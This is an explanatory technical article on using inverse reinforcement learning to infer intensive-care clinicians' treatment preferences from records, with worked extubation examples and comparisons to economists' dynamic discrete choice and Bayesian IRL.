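# Inferring clinicians' preferences from treatment records with inverse reinforcement learning

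## What does it mean to infer a clinician's preferences from treatment records?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring the goals that would explain recorded decisions. In medicine, the decisions come from treatment records, most often those of intensive care units. A *reward function* represents the goals by giving each patient state, or each combination of state and treatment, a number for how desirable it is. Researchers treat this function as a statement of what the clinicians preferred. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000, but Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) still found little clinical work to build on in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*.

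They studied a decision that intensive care staff face all the time. A patient has spent five days on a mechanical ventilator, breathing through a tube in the windpipe, and the lungs are recovering. Staff must decide whether to remove the tube today (*extubation*) or leave it in for another day. *Liberation from Mechanical Ventilation in Acute Hypoxemic Respiratory Failure* (Burns, Bosma and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between removing it too early and too late. Long ventilation leads to weak breathing muscles, airway injury and pneumonia, and the incidence of pneumonia climbs steeply after the fifth day. But if the patient cannot cope without the machine, staff have to put the tube back, and reintubation is associated with a roughly eight- to tenfold rise in mortality. (Some of that rise presumably reflects how ill these patients already were.) Extubation fails in about 10% to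 20% of patients, according to *Ventilator Settings and Monitoring Variables Associated with Extubation Failure* (2026).

Tests can't reliably predict which patients will manage without the breathing tube. Burns and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 studies of the best-known bedside index, the ratio of breathing rate to breath size. It correctly identified 83% of the patients who would manage without the tube, but only 58% of those who would not. Two competent doctors can look at the same chart and disagree, and part of the reason may be that they differ in how much they mind each kind of error.

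### The decision as a model

Researchers model such decisions as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which represents choices made in sequence. The *state* describes the patient at one moment. Yu and colleagues used thirteen measurements, including heart rate, oxygen saturation, ventilator pressures and age, at ten-minute intervals. The *action* is what the clinician does. Yu and colleagues defined eight possible actions, each combining ventilator on or off with one of four levels of the sedative propofol.

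*Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. Liu, Ngiam and Feng (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support*, compare them to the patient's biological system, which responds to treatment in ways the clinician can influence but not fully control. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A patient's history often matters too, so modellers try to include the relevant parts of it in the state.

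The *reward*, written $r(s,a)$ for state $s$ and action $a$, scores each step. Yu and colleagues built theirs from terms for stable vital signs, for successful extubation and for time spent on the ventilator. A *policy*, written π, says which action the clinician takes in each state, or with what probability. One patient's recorded sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, or a *demonstration* when an algorithm learns from it. The quantity that a good policy makes as large as possible is the expected return:

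$$J(\pi) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $t$ counts time steps up to the last one, $T$, and $E_\pi$ is an average over the courses a patient might take under the policy. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Its effect depends on the length of the time step. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) modelled ventilator settings for Covid-19 patients in one-hour steps. With hourly steps and a γ of 0.99, a reintubation one day ahead keeps 79% of its weight, compared with 24% for ten-minute steps and the same γ.

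The last term is the *Q-value*, the total future reward to expect from giving a certain treatment in a certain state and following a stated policy afterwards. Some invented numbers show how it works. Let each extra day on the ventilator cost 1 and a reintubation cost $c$, and ignore discounting. Suppose the risk of reintubation is 20% if the tube comes out today and 10% if it comes out tomorrow. Then

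$$Q(\text{today}) = -0.2c, \qquad Q(\text{wait}) = -1 - 0.1c$$

If $c$ is 5, the Q-values are −1 for removing the tube today and −1.5 for waiting, so the tube should come out today. If $c$ is 20, they are −4 and −3, so it is better to wait. The two options are equally good at $c = 10$.

The same arithmetic can be used to infer a clinician's preferences from their decisions, which is what IRL does on a larger scale. A clinician who waits with this patient acts as if a reintubation is worse than ten more days on the ventilator, while one who removes the tube acts as if it is less bad than that. One decision gives only a bound on $c$, but decisions about many patients with different risks can tighten it.

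### Finding a policy, copying one, or finding the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that chess suits this well, because a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and the program can play against itself indefinitely. Clinical researchers cannot let a program experiment on ventilated patients, so they depend on *offline learning*, which uses only stored records. They also have to write the reward themselves. Roggeveen and colleagues, for example, combined measures of gas exchange with death, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge to form their reward.

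*Behavioural cloning* learns to predict the clinician's action directly from the patient's state, without using a reward. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the core of the task as estimating the probability of each treatment in each state under current practice. Rawat and Rust note that this does not require assuming the recorded actions were good. Cloning may be enough for forecasting what staff will do next month in the same unit with the same equipment.

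A policy cloned from treatment records becomes unreliable when conditions change. With the risks above, a clinician for whom a reintubation is as bad as twelve days on the ventilator would wait, because the Q-values are −2.4 for extubating today and −2.2 for waiting. Suppose the hospital then starts giving high-flow nasal oxygen after extubation, which Burns and colleagues report probably lowers the rate of reintubation. If it cut the two risks to 12% and 6%, the Q-values would become −1.44 and −1.72, and the same preferences would favour extubating today. A policy cloned from the old records would still delay. Economists estimate preferences for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's car market, where taxes on new cars had long been high and had varied little. The economists estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict behaviour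 under other rates.

IRL infers the reward from the recorded decisions. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, a survey of 246 articles on reinforcement learning in healthcare, present it as an alternative to hand-written rewards, which designers can easily get wrong. In their account, IRL learns the reward from expert demonstrations, even sub-optimal ones, and a planner then uses that reward to find a better policy that still fits the clinician's goals. For this to work, the demonstrations must be good enough to show what the clinicians wanted but still leave room for improvement.

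The method assumes that the recorded clinicians acted optimally or nearly so, meaning that in each state they chose a treatment with the highest or nearly the highest Q-value under their own reward function. Their actions are evidence of their aims only if the two are linked in some such way, but real clinicians also make mistakes and follow habits.

### Why anyone would want the reward

Some of the interest in inferring clinicians' preferences is curiosity about how they practice. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common use of IRL in healthcare as asking which implicit objectives guided past treatment. Written guidelines do not settle this. The extubation criteria that Yu and colleagues took from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania are thresholds, including a respiratory rate of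 at most 30, a heart rate of at most 130, and an oxygen saturation of at least 88%. They don't specify how to weigh hours on the ventilator against the risk of reintubation, which doctors must do every time they decide whether to extubate.

Designers of treatment recommenders have a more practical motive, because their algorithms need a goal and nobody can write that goal down in full. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe a sepsis model that received a reward of 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. They object that this reward leaves out length of stay and cost. It also comes only at the end, so the algorithm has little information for judging the dozens of decisions before it.

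Adding intermediate goals by hand creates other problems. Riachi and colleagues describe another sepsis model, whose designers penalised high organ-failure scores. The resulting policy recommended *less* aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. One explanation is that aggressively treated severe cases always incurred the penalty because the patients were so ill, and the records contained no untreated severe cases for comparison. Even with a sensible list of goals, designers must still decide how to weight them. Roggeveen and colleagues trained policies under six weightings of short-term and final rewards. Of the 17,182 policies that did well at first, 44% were suboptimal when the team judged them with a different weighting. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) accordingly treats IRL as a data-driven alternative to setting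 the reward by hand.

A reward can also be used to audit treatment decisions. Roggeveen and colleagues subtract the Q-value of the physician's action from that of the action the model recommends, and propose that clinicians review the decisions where the difference is large. Their reward was written by hand. An inferred reward would allow each decision to be compared with the priorities that the same group of clinicians seems to follow elsewhere. This could reveal inconsistent decisions, but it would be unlikely to reveal a bad priority shared by the whole unit, because the algorithm would have learned that priority as part of the reward.

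### Whose preferences, and how they come to light

IRL estimates what economists call *revealed preferences*, which researchers infer from what people actually did. *Scaling up health interventions in resource-poor countries* (2006) traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson and contrasts it with *stated preferences*, which people express in interviews or in answer to hypothetical cases. Researchers usually measure stated preferences with a discrete choice experiment, in which respondents choose between described options and a statistical model estimates how much each feature counted.

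Bassford, Krucien and colleagues (2019) ran a choice experiment on intensive care admissions in *U.K. Intensivists' Preferences for Patient Admission to ICU*. A team in Amsterdam ran one on life support decisions in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (2026). For the Amsterdam study, intensivists and choice researchers first agreed on the criteria that would lead a doctor to continue life support, continue it for a limited trial, or withdraw it. They then built written cases from those criteria, removed the clinically implausible combinations, and ran the experiment online.

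The Amsterdam researchers knew exactly what information each respondent had, because they had written it. But their results are open to what *Heterogeneity in preferences for outcomes of integrated care* (2022) calls hypothetical bias, the gap between what people choose on a questionnaire and what they choose when the consequences are real. Treatment records come from decisions with real consequences, but nobody controlled what the doctor saw or which options were available at the time. Yu and colleagues mention that shortages on the ward can affect how long patients stay in intensive care and how often staff intubate and extubate them. An early extubation in the records may therefore be partly due to the queue for beds. If a choice experiment and an IRL analysis ever gave the same weights for the same doctors, the agreement would be stronger evidence than either result alone, because the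 two methods have different sources of error.

Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, observe that IRL studies recover a single implicit objective for the provider and leave out what patients say they want. In practice, the clinician's objective and the patient's wishes are hard to separate. According to *Intensive care clinicians' experiences of palliative withdrawal of mechanical ventilation* (2025), most deaths in intensive care follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and patients' preferences are often the reason for limiting it. A doctor who removes a breathing tube because a dying patient no longer wants it has not misjudged whether the patient can breathe unaided, but in a table of states and actions the event can look like a failed extubation. Yu and colleagues excluded patients who did not leave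 hospital alive, which removes most such cases but also removes every decision in which clinicians had to weigh survival against comfort and the patient died.

### What the MIMIC databases contain

Most of this research uses MIMIC, a set of public databases drawn from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers nearly forty thousand adults from 2001 to 2012. The current release of its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), covers 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. Because the periods overlap, a MIMIC-III finding that reappears in MIMIC-IV may rest partly on the same patients. Researchers can't match individuals across the two versions because the curators gave all patients new identifiers, but they can avoid the overlap by restricting the older data to a subset that the curators released for this purpose.

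MIMIC-IV contains rich data for studying treatment decisions, including infusions with start time, end time and rate, periods of mechanical ventilation, laboratory results, and whatever staff charted at the bedside. Its gaps matter more for inferring the reasons behind those decisions. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, explain that the free-text notes consist of discharge summaries and radiology reports, so a doctor's daily reasoning is mostly absent. The curators also removed the social history from the summaries to protect privacy. Laboratories usually report interim results of microbiology cultures to the treating team, but the database has only the final result, so a researcher can see that a patient received an antibiotic without seeing the interim result that prompted it.

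A researcher also can't easily tell who made a treatment decision. Prescriptions carry a code for the provider who ordered them, but a ventilation entry identifies only the person who typed it in. In studies of ventilator weaning, "the clinician" is usually a composite of everyone who worked in the units studied over a decade or more.

Researchers narrow the record further when they define the state. Burns and colleagues list a weak cough and heavy secretions among the common reasons for failed extubation, but neither is among the thirteen measurements that Yu and colleagues used. In the earlier example, the patient's invented risks were 20% today and 10% tomorrow. Suppose the doctor hears a weak cough, puts today's risk at 40%, and expects physiotherapy overnight to bring it down to 10%. If she waits, her choice implies only that she thinks a reintubation is worse than about three and a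 third days on the ventilator. An analyst who has the 20% figure and doesn't know about the cough will conclude that she thinks it is worse than ten days.

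## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward from observed treatments?

The extubation example had only two options and one unknown penalty. Treatment records contain thousands of patient states, several possible treatments for each, and consequences that may take days to appear. IRL algorithms compare what clinicians did with what they could have done, and adjust the reward until the clinicians' choices are the best under it, or at least likely. This comparison requires knowing where the other choices would have led, and medical records often can't supply that information.

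### Rewards that make the observed treatment optimal

Ng and Russell's founding paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, first describes every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the patient's state, and let $a^*$ be the treatment clinicians choose in each state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one per state, and $P_a$ the table of transition probabilities under treatment $a$. The value of a state is its reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by $\gamma$, so the list of values is $V = R + \gamma P_{a^*}V$. Solving for $V$ gives $V = (I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

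The clinicians' policy is optimal if no other treatment leads, on average, to states with a higher value. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this condition in a few lines: the reward for the present state is the same whatever the clinician does, so it cancels, and only the next states matter. Substituting the expression for $V$ gives one inequality for each state and each alternative treatment $a$:

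$$(P_{a^*}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R \ge 0$$

Any reward that is equal in all states, such as zero everywhere, satisfies these inequalities, because each one becomes $0 \ge 0$. Under such a reward, every treatment is as good as any other, including the one the clinicians chose.

The extubation example has the same problem. If a day on the ventilator carries a penalty of $d$ and a reintubation carries a penalty of $c$, waiting is optimal when $0.1c \ge d$. This inequality holds when both penalties are zero, and when $d$ is 1, it holds whether $c$ is 11 or 10,000.

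To pick one reward, Ng and Russell looked for the one that makes the observed action beat the alternatives by the widest margin, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). Multiplying all the rewards by ten would also multiply the margin by ten, so they capped the rewards. They also subtracted a penalty for large rewards to favour solutions in which most states have a reward of zero.

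This rule excludes the all-zero reward in many cases, but it can select an odd one instead. In the extubation example, the margin is $0.1c-d$. If $c$ and $d$ must both lie between 0 and 10, the margin is widest when $c$ is 10 and $d$ is 0, which would mean that the doctor sees no harm in another day on the ventilator. Subtracting a penalty of $\lambda(c+d)$ leaves that answer unchanged when $\lambda$ is below 0.1 and makes both values zero when $\lambda$ is above 0.1, although nothing in the doctor's behaviour supports either extreme.

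### Matching what clinicians achieve on average

Instead of a separate reward for every state, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a short list of *features*, which are measurable things that the expert might care about. The reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $w$ lists their weights. The expected return of a policy then takes a simple form:

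$$J(\pi) = w\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = E_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. Suppose the features are days on the ventilator and number of reintubations, with weights of −1 and −10 and no discounting. If clinicians average 2 days and 0.1 reintubations per patient, their expected return is −3. A policy that averages 4 days and 0.3 reintubations has an expected return of −7.

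Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes its feature expectations. It then finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert more than a negligible lead. Some mixture of the policies found then has nearly the same feature expectations as the expert, so it earns nearly the same return under any weights of limited size, including the expert's unknown weights.

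Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations are enough. With ten features, a discount factor of 0.99 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 12,000 trajectories for matching the expert to within a tenth of the largest possible return. For matching to within a hundredth, it gives about 1.2 million, nearly thirteen times the number of intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer trajectories may well be enough.

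But the guarantee covers the policy's performance, and Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward. This is a serious limitation for a researcher who wants to know how clinicians weigh reintubation against time on the ventilator, though it hardly matters for a robot that only has to drive well.

Matching averages doesn't fully determine the policy either. Clinicians could average two days of ventilation per patient by ventilating everyone for two days, or by ventilating half the patients for one day and half for three.

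### Maximum entropy IRL

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed a way to choose among the many patterns of behaviour with the same averages. They also wanted to allow for imperfect experts, because margin methods work badly when no reward makes the recorded behaviour clearly better than everything else. This often happens when people make mistakes or the state leaves out something they were responding to.

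Their solution is to choose the probability distribution over trajectories that matches the observed feature counts and is otherwise as spread out as possible. *Entropy* is the measure of that spread. When each action has a certain outcome, the distribution is

$$P(\tau\mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot f_\tau}}{Z(w)}$$

where $f_\tau$ contains the feature counts of trajectory τ, and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two trajectories with the same total reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as probable. A poor decision is unlikely under this model but possible, so one mistake in the records doesn't rule out a reward.

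The algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. It does so by repeatedly moving the weights in the direction in which the log-likelihood $L$ rises fastest, which is the gradient:

$$\nabla L(w) = \text{observed feature counts} - \text{expected feature counts under } w$$

Take the clinicians who average 2 ventilator days and 0.1 reintubations. Start with both weights at zero, so that no course of treatment scores better than another and the model's patients receive something close to random care. Suppose they average 4 days and 0.3 reintubations. The gradient is

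$$(2,\;0.1)-(4,\;0.3) = (-2,\;-0.2)$$

With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are −0.2 for a ventilator day and −0.02 for a reintubation. Both are now penalties, because patients had fewer ventilator days and reintubations under the clinicians than under the model.

At this stage the reward penalizes a reintubation only a tenth as much as a day on the ventilator, which no doctor would accept. The ratio is this low because days come in larger numbers than reintubations, so their weight changes faster. The algorithm then predicts how patients would fare under the new weights and compares the results with the clinicians' again. Suppose ventilation falls to 2 days but premature extubations raise reintubations to 0.35. The gradient becomes (0, −0.25), so the next step changes only the reintubation weight, from −0.02 to −0.045. The weights stop changing when the model's averages equal the clinicians'.

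Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On trips withheld from training, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route achieved 72.4%, and a margin-based method achieved 75.3%. The gain was modest, and the setting was favourable because a left turn at a given junction always leads to the same street.

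Treatments have uncertain outcomes, and Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 model handles this with an approximation that assumes the uncertainty has little effect on behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that this model is biased towards risk. Suppose a safe treatment always gives a reward of −2, and a gamble gives 0 or −4 with equal chances. Both average −2, but the model makes the probability of choosing each treatment proportional to the average of its exponentiated rewards. That average is 0.14 for the safe treatment and 0.51 for the gamble, so the model predicts that clinicians will gamble almost four times as often as they choose the safe treatment. If the records show cautious clinicians, the algorithm has to distort the reward weights to fit their choices.

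Ziebart and colleagues fixed this in 2010 with *maximum causal entropy* IRL, which counts only the randomness in the choice of action, not in what happens to the patient. The resulting policy picks each treatment with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. Researchers call this rule *Boltzmann rationality* when they assume people follow it, and Bayesian IRL uses a version of it.

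### Adversarial IRL

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019), which includes work on sepsis treatment, describes apprenticeship learning as a game between two players. One player chooses weights that make the learned policy score as poorly as possible relative to the expert, and the other improves the policy in response. Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a similar game, but it replaces the weights with a classifier and so doesn't need a hand-picked list of features.

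The classifier, or *discriminator*, receives single steps, each made up of a state, a treatment and the next state. Some come from the clinicians' records and others from the current policy, and it estimates the probability $D$ that a step came from the clinicians. The policy then trains on a reward that is high for steps the classifier takes for the clinicians' own. The two take turns until the classifier can do no better than guess. The reward comes from the form that Fu and colleagues gave the classifier:

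$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. The function $g$ is the state reward, which researchers read as the clinicians' goals, and the rest of $f$ is a *shaping term*. When the shaping terms are summed over a whole stay, they cancel except for the value of $h$ at the beginning and the end. If $h$ is zero once the patient has left the unit, only $-h$ of the first state remains. No treatment can change that value, so the shaping term doesn't affect which policy is best.

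When training succeeds, the classifier can only guess, so $D = \tfrac12$ and $e^f = \pi(a\mid s)$. This makes $f$ the log probability that clinicians choose that treatment. Under Boltzmann rationality, this log probability equals the treatment's Q-value minus the value of the state. If the treatment's outcome is certain, the Q-value is the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so $f = r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. The split works because it gives the classifier's $f$ this same form, with $g$ in place of the reward and $h$ in place of the value.

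Separating out the reward makes it usable in other settings. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy trained with an earlier adversarial method, which did not separate out the reward, failed completely. The robot learned a new way to crawl when it was trained with the reward from adversarial IRL.

Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward, up to a constant, only if outcomes are certain and the reward depends on the state alone. Outcomes in intensive care are uncertain, and it is doubtful that the reward depends on the state alone. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez consider state-only goals a fair description of intensive care. But in their opening example, a doctor gives a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood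 pressure) and keeps the dose low because the drug itself can do harm. A state-only reward can reflect that caution only if the harm appears in the recorded measurements.

### The outcomes of policies nobody followed

All the methods that search by trial policies are hard to apply to medical records, because each round proposes a new policy and the algorithm must find out how patients would fare under it. Abbeel and Ng's method needs the policy's feature expectations, maximum entropy IRL needs its expected feature counts, and adversarial IRL needs steps sampled from it. In a robot simulation, the algorithm can run the policy to get these, but with treatment records it has to work out the consequences of decisions that clinicians rarely or never made.

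The most common approach is to use the records to estimate a transition model, which describes how states change. Belogolovsky and colleagues note that most work on apprenticeship learning treats this as a separate task, fitting the model first and then running the algorithm as if the model were correct. Errors in the model can therefore lead to errors in the reward.

Suppose that for one group of patients the true risk of reintubation is 40% if they are extubated today and 10% if they are extubated tomorrow, so clinicians nearly always wait. The few patients they extubate today have an unusually strong cough, which the records don't mention, and only 10% of them are reintubated. A model fitted to these records will estimate the risk at 10% on both days. Under that model, waiting adds a day on the ventilator and has no benefit, however bad clinicians consider reintubation. The algorithm can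 then make waiting optimal only by assigning a reward under which clinicians don't mind, or even like, keeping patients on ventilators.

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez avoided fitting a model of this kind. To simulate a treatment, their algorithm finds the recorded patients who received it in the most similar state, and uses what happened next to one of them. Every simulated next state is therefore one that a real patient reached, which prevents physiologically absurd predictions. But this doesn't solve the problem of the strong cough, because the nearest neighbours who received the rare treatment may still differ from the patient in ways that nobody recorded. When there are too few neighbours, the algorithm widens the search to less similar patients or uses patients who received a similar treatment. A simulated high dose may then have the recorded consequences of a lower one, and this is most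 likely for rare treatments.

Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, estimated the feature expectations directly, with no transition model. They trained a neural network to predict the *successor features* $\mu^\pi(s,a)$, the feature totals to expect after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy π. For each recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, the prediction should satisfy

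$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\, E_{a'\sim\pi}\left[\mu^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

This is the same recursion that defines a Q-value, with features in place of rewards. For example, a patient's blood pressure might recover between 8 a.m. and noon on a low vasopressor dose, while the trial policy would stop the drug at noon. The network learns from the recorded change during the morning plus its own prediction for stopping the drug in the noon state. If no clinician ever stopped the drug in a similar state, that prediction is a guess, and the recursion carries any error back to every earlier state. Riachi and colleagues describe the same weakness in offline reinforcement learning, where Q-values for unseen treatments can be too high even if the records come from an optimal policy.

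Lee and colleagues therefore began from a policy already close to the clinicians' own, as did Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez. Lee and colleagues got theirs from an imitation network that learned to predict both the clinician's action and the patient's next state. They tested the method on vasopressor doses for 17,898 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with five dose levels and four-hour steps. They measured *action matching*, the share of recorded decisions in which the policy picks the clinician's dose level.

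| Method | Action matching |
|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | 80% |
| Imitation network, then IRL with successor features | 79% |
| Two older offline IRL methods, from the same start | 39% and 36% |
| Imitation without next-state prediction | 29% |
| Random choice | 20% |

The older methods moved far from the clinicians' behaviour even with the same start, so the successor features were clearly more stable. However, the new method did not converge without the imitation network either, and it matched the clinicians' behaviour no better after IRL than before it. Lee and colleagues reply that imitation yields no reward, whereas they found a reward whose best policy reproduces most of the clinicians' choices. That is a fair defence, but it shows only that such a reward exists, and many other rewards might fit equally well. They add in an appendix that the training loop may diverge because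 offline learning has no outside check to correct it.

Starting with policies close to the clinicians' own also limits what the algorithm can learn. A reward is informative because it explains why clinicians rejected the alternatives. The records allow reliable estimates of outcomes for alternatives that differ little from usual care, but clinicians' rejection of them reveals little about strong preferences. A drastically different policy would reveal more if its effects on patients were known.

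### The same problem in economics

Economists had been inferring preferences from sequences of decisions since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Their model also has states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward, but they have a different explanation for why two people in the same recorded state choose differently. They add a *shock* to the value of each option, which the decision-maker can see and the analyst can't. A doctor picks the treatment with the highest total of Q-value and shock, so she always acts optimally, but her choices look partly random to the analyst.

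If the shocks are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of each treatment is

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

where β is large when the shocks are small. This is the formula for Boltzmann rationality, and as Rawat and Rust show, the Q-values also satisfy the same equations as in maximum causal entropy IRL. The two fields arrived at one model from different stories. In economics, the doctor who departs from the predicted treatment knows something that the analyst doesn't. In IRL, the same departure usually counts as noise or a mistake. The formula fits the records equally well under both readings.

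Economists also found a way of estimating the reward that avoids most trial policies. Their original method, the *nested fixed point* algorithm, resembles maximum entropy IRL: it tries some weights, solves for the optimal policy, checks the fit and tries again. In 1993 Hotz and Miller took a shortcut, the *conditional choice probability* estimator. With β set to 1, the formula implies that

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a'\mid s)} = Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$$

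The left-hand side comes straight from the records, as the frequencies with which clinicians chose each treatment. Suppose the tube must come out either today or tomorrow. In patients with reintubation risks of 20% and 10%, clinicians wait 62% of the time. In patients with risks of 40% and 10%, they wait 92% of the time. The Q-values of waiting exceed those of extubating today by $0.1c-d$ and $0.3c-d$, so

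$$0.1c-d=\log\frac{62}{38}\approx 0.49, \qquad 0.3c-d=\log\frac{92}{8}\approx 2.44$$

The solution is a $c$ of about 9.8 and a $d$ of about 0.49, which makes a reintubation as bad as 20 days on the ventilator. Only the ratio is meaningful, because the sizes of $c$ and $d$ depend on the choice of β.

In problems with more steps, the method needs the feature totals that follow each treatment if clinicians then carry on as usual. These are the successor features of Lee and colleagues, calculated only for the clinicians' own policy. As long as clinicians gave each treatment often enough to show its effects, the algorithm never has to estimate what would happen to patients under a policy that nobody followed. However, its results are sensitive to rare choices. If the early extubation rate in the second group had by chance been 4% instead of 8%, the same equations would have given 16 days instead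 of 20.

Recent work has combined this shortcut with machine learning. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 method by Adusumilli and Eckardt that estimates the feature totals directly from recorded steps, without a transition model, and then corrects the reward weights for errors in those estimates. Kang and colleagues, also in 2025, replaced the weighted features with neural networks. To identify the reward, they have to assume that its value is already known for one action in every state. Rawat and Rust discuss the example of a reader who can stop buying episodes of a serial, where this assumption may be reasonable because stopping costs nothing. Intensive care has no such neutral option, because withholding a treatment also has consequences.

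Economists are also more explicit about what the decision-maker believes. They use the term *rational expectations* for the assumption that people's beliefs about the future match the true probabilities. IRL studies usually make the same assumption without naming it. If doctors overestimate the risk of reintubation, both methods will overstate how much the doctors dislike reintubation.

Another strength of the economic tradition is that its methods can provide confidence intervals. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note that flexible IRL methods generally give no valid confidence intervals, while the classical economic methods give them only if the analyst has chosen the right formula for the reward. They developed intervals that don't depend on such a formula, and they list clinical decisions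 among the possible uses.

Van der Laan and colleagues start by showing that the logarithm of the clinicians' choice probabilities can serve as a reward. If clinicians extubate 25% of patients in some state, extubating scores log 0.25, or −1.39, and waiting scores −0.29. This reward reproduces the clinicians' behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it. Even so, van der Laan and colleagues proved that it gives the correct *difference* in expected return between two policies, provided that patients respond to treatment as they did in the records. A researcher could estimate how much better or worse one protocol is than another by the clinicians' own standards without identifying those standards. The proof requires every treatment to have some minimum probability in every state. Intensive care records don't meet that requirement where clinicians always give a treatment, as in the severe sepsis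 cases that Riachi and colleagues describe.

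## What does the Bayesian version add, and how is it computed?

In the invented extubation data, Hotz and Miller's estimator made a reintubation as bad as 20 days on the ventilator, and a small change in one extubation rate lowered that to 16 days. A single estimate doesn't show how many other values would fit the records nearly as well. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) warns that IRL methods that return only one reward can mislead for this reason. Bayesian IRL gives every candidate reward a probability, based on how plausible that reward seemed beforehand and how well it explains the treatments clinicians gave.

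### Prior, likelihood and posterior

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) set out the original model. The model starts with a *prior* $P(R)$, a probability distribution over reward functions that the analyst chooses before looking at the records. An analyst who doesn't know what to expect can make all rewards between two limits equally probable. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero suits problems in which most states matter little, and a U-shaped one suits problems with a few goal states that matter a lot.

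All these priors treat the reward of each state as independent of the others. This assumption is implausible in medicine, because a patient with an oxygen saturation of 91% is in much the same condition as one with 92%. Ramachandran and Amir also tried a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states. In simulated adventure games, they recovered the rewards more accurately with it than with the independent priors.

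The *likelihood* is the probability that clinicians would have given the recorded treatments if $R$ were their reward:

$$P(D\mid R)=\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Here $D$ is the set of recorded states and treatments, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow Q-values. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the Q-value under $R$ of giving treatment $a$ now and acting optimally from then on. The formula therefore assumes, somewhat oddly, that clinicians may choose a suboptimal treatment now but plan as if all their later choices will be optimal. In maximum causal entropy IRL, by contrast, the Q-values allow for randomness in later choices.

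Multiplying the probabilities assumes that clinicians follow a fixed policy and that their decisions are independent given the reward. Four decisions one doctor makes out of the same habit therefore count as much as four decisions by four doctors who each thought the case through.

Bayes' theorem combines the two parts into the *posterior*, the probability of each reward in the light of the records:

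$$P(R\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

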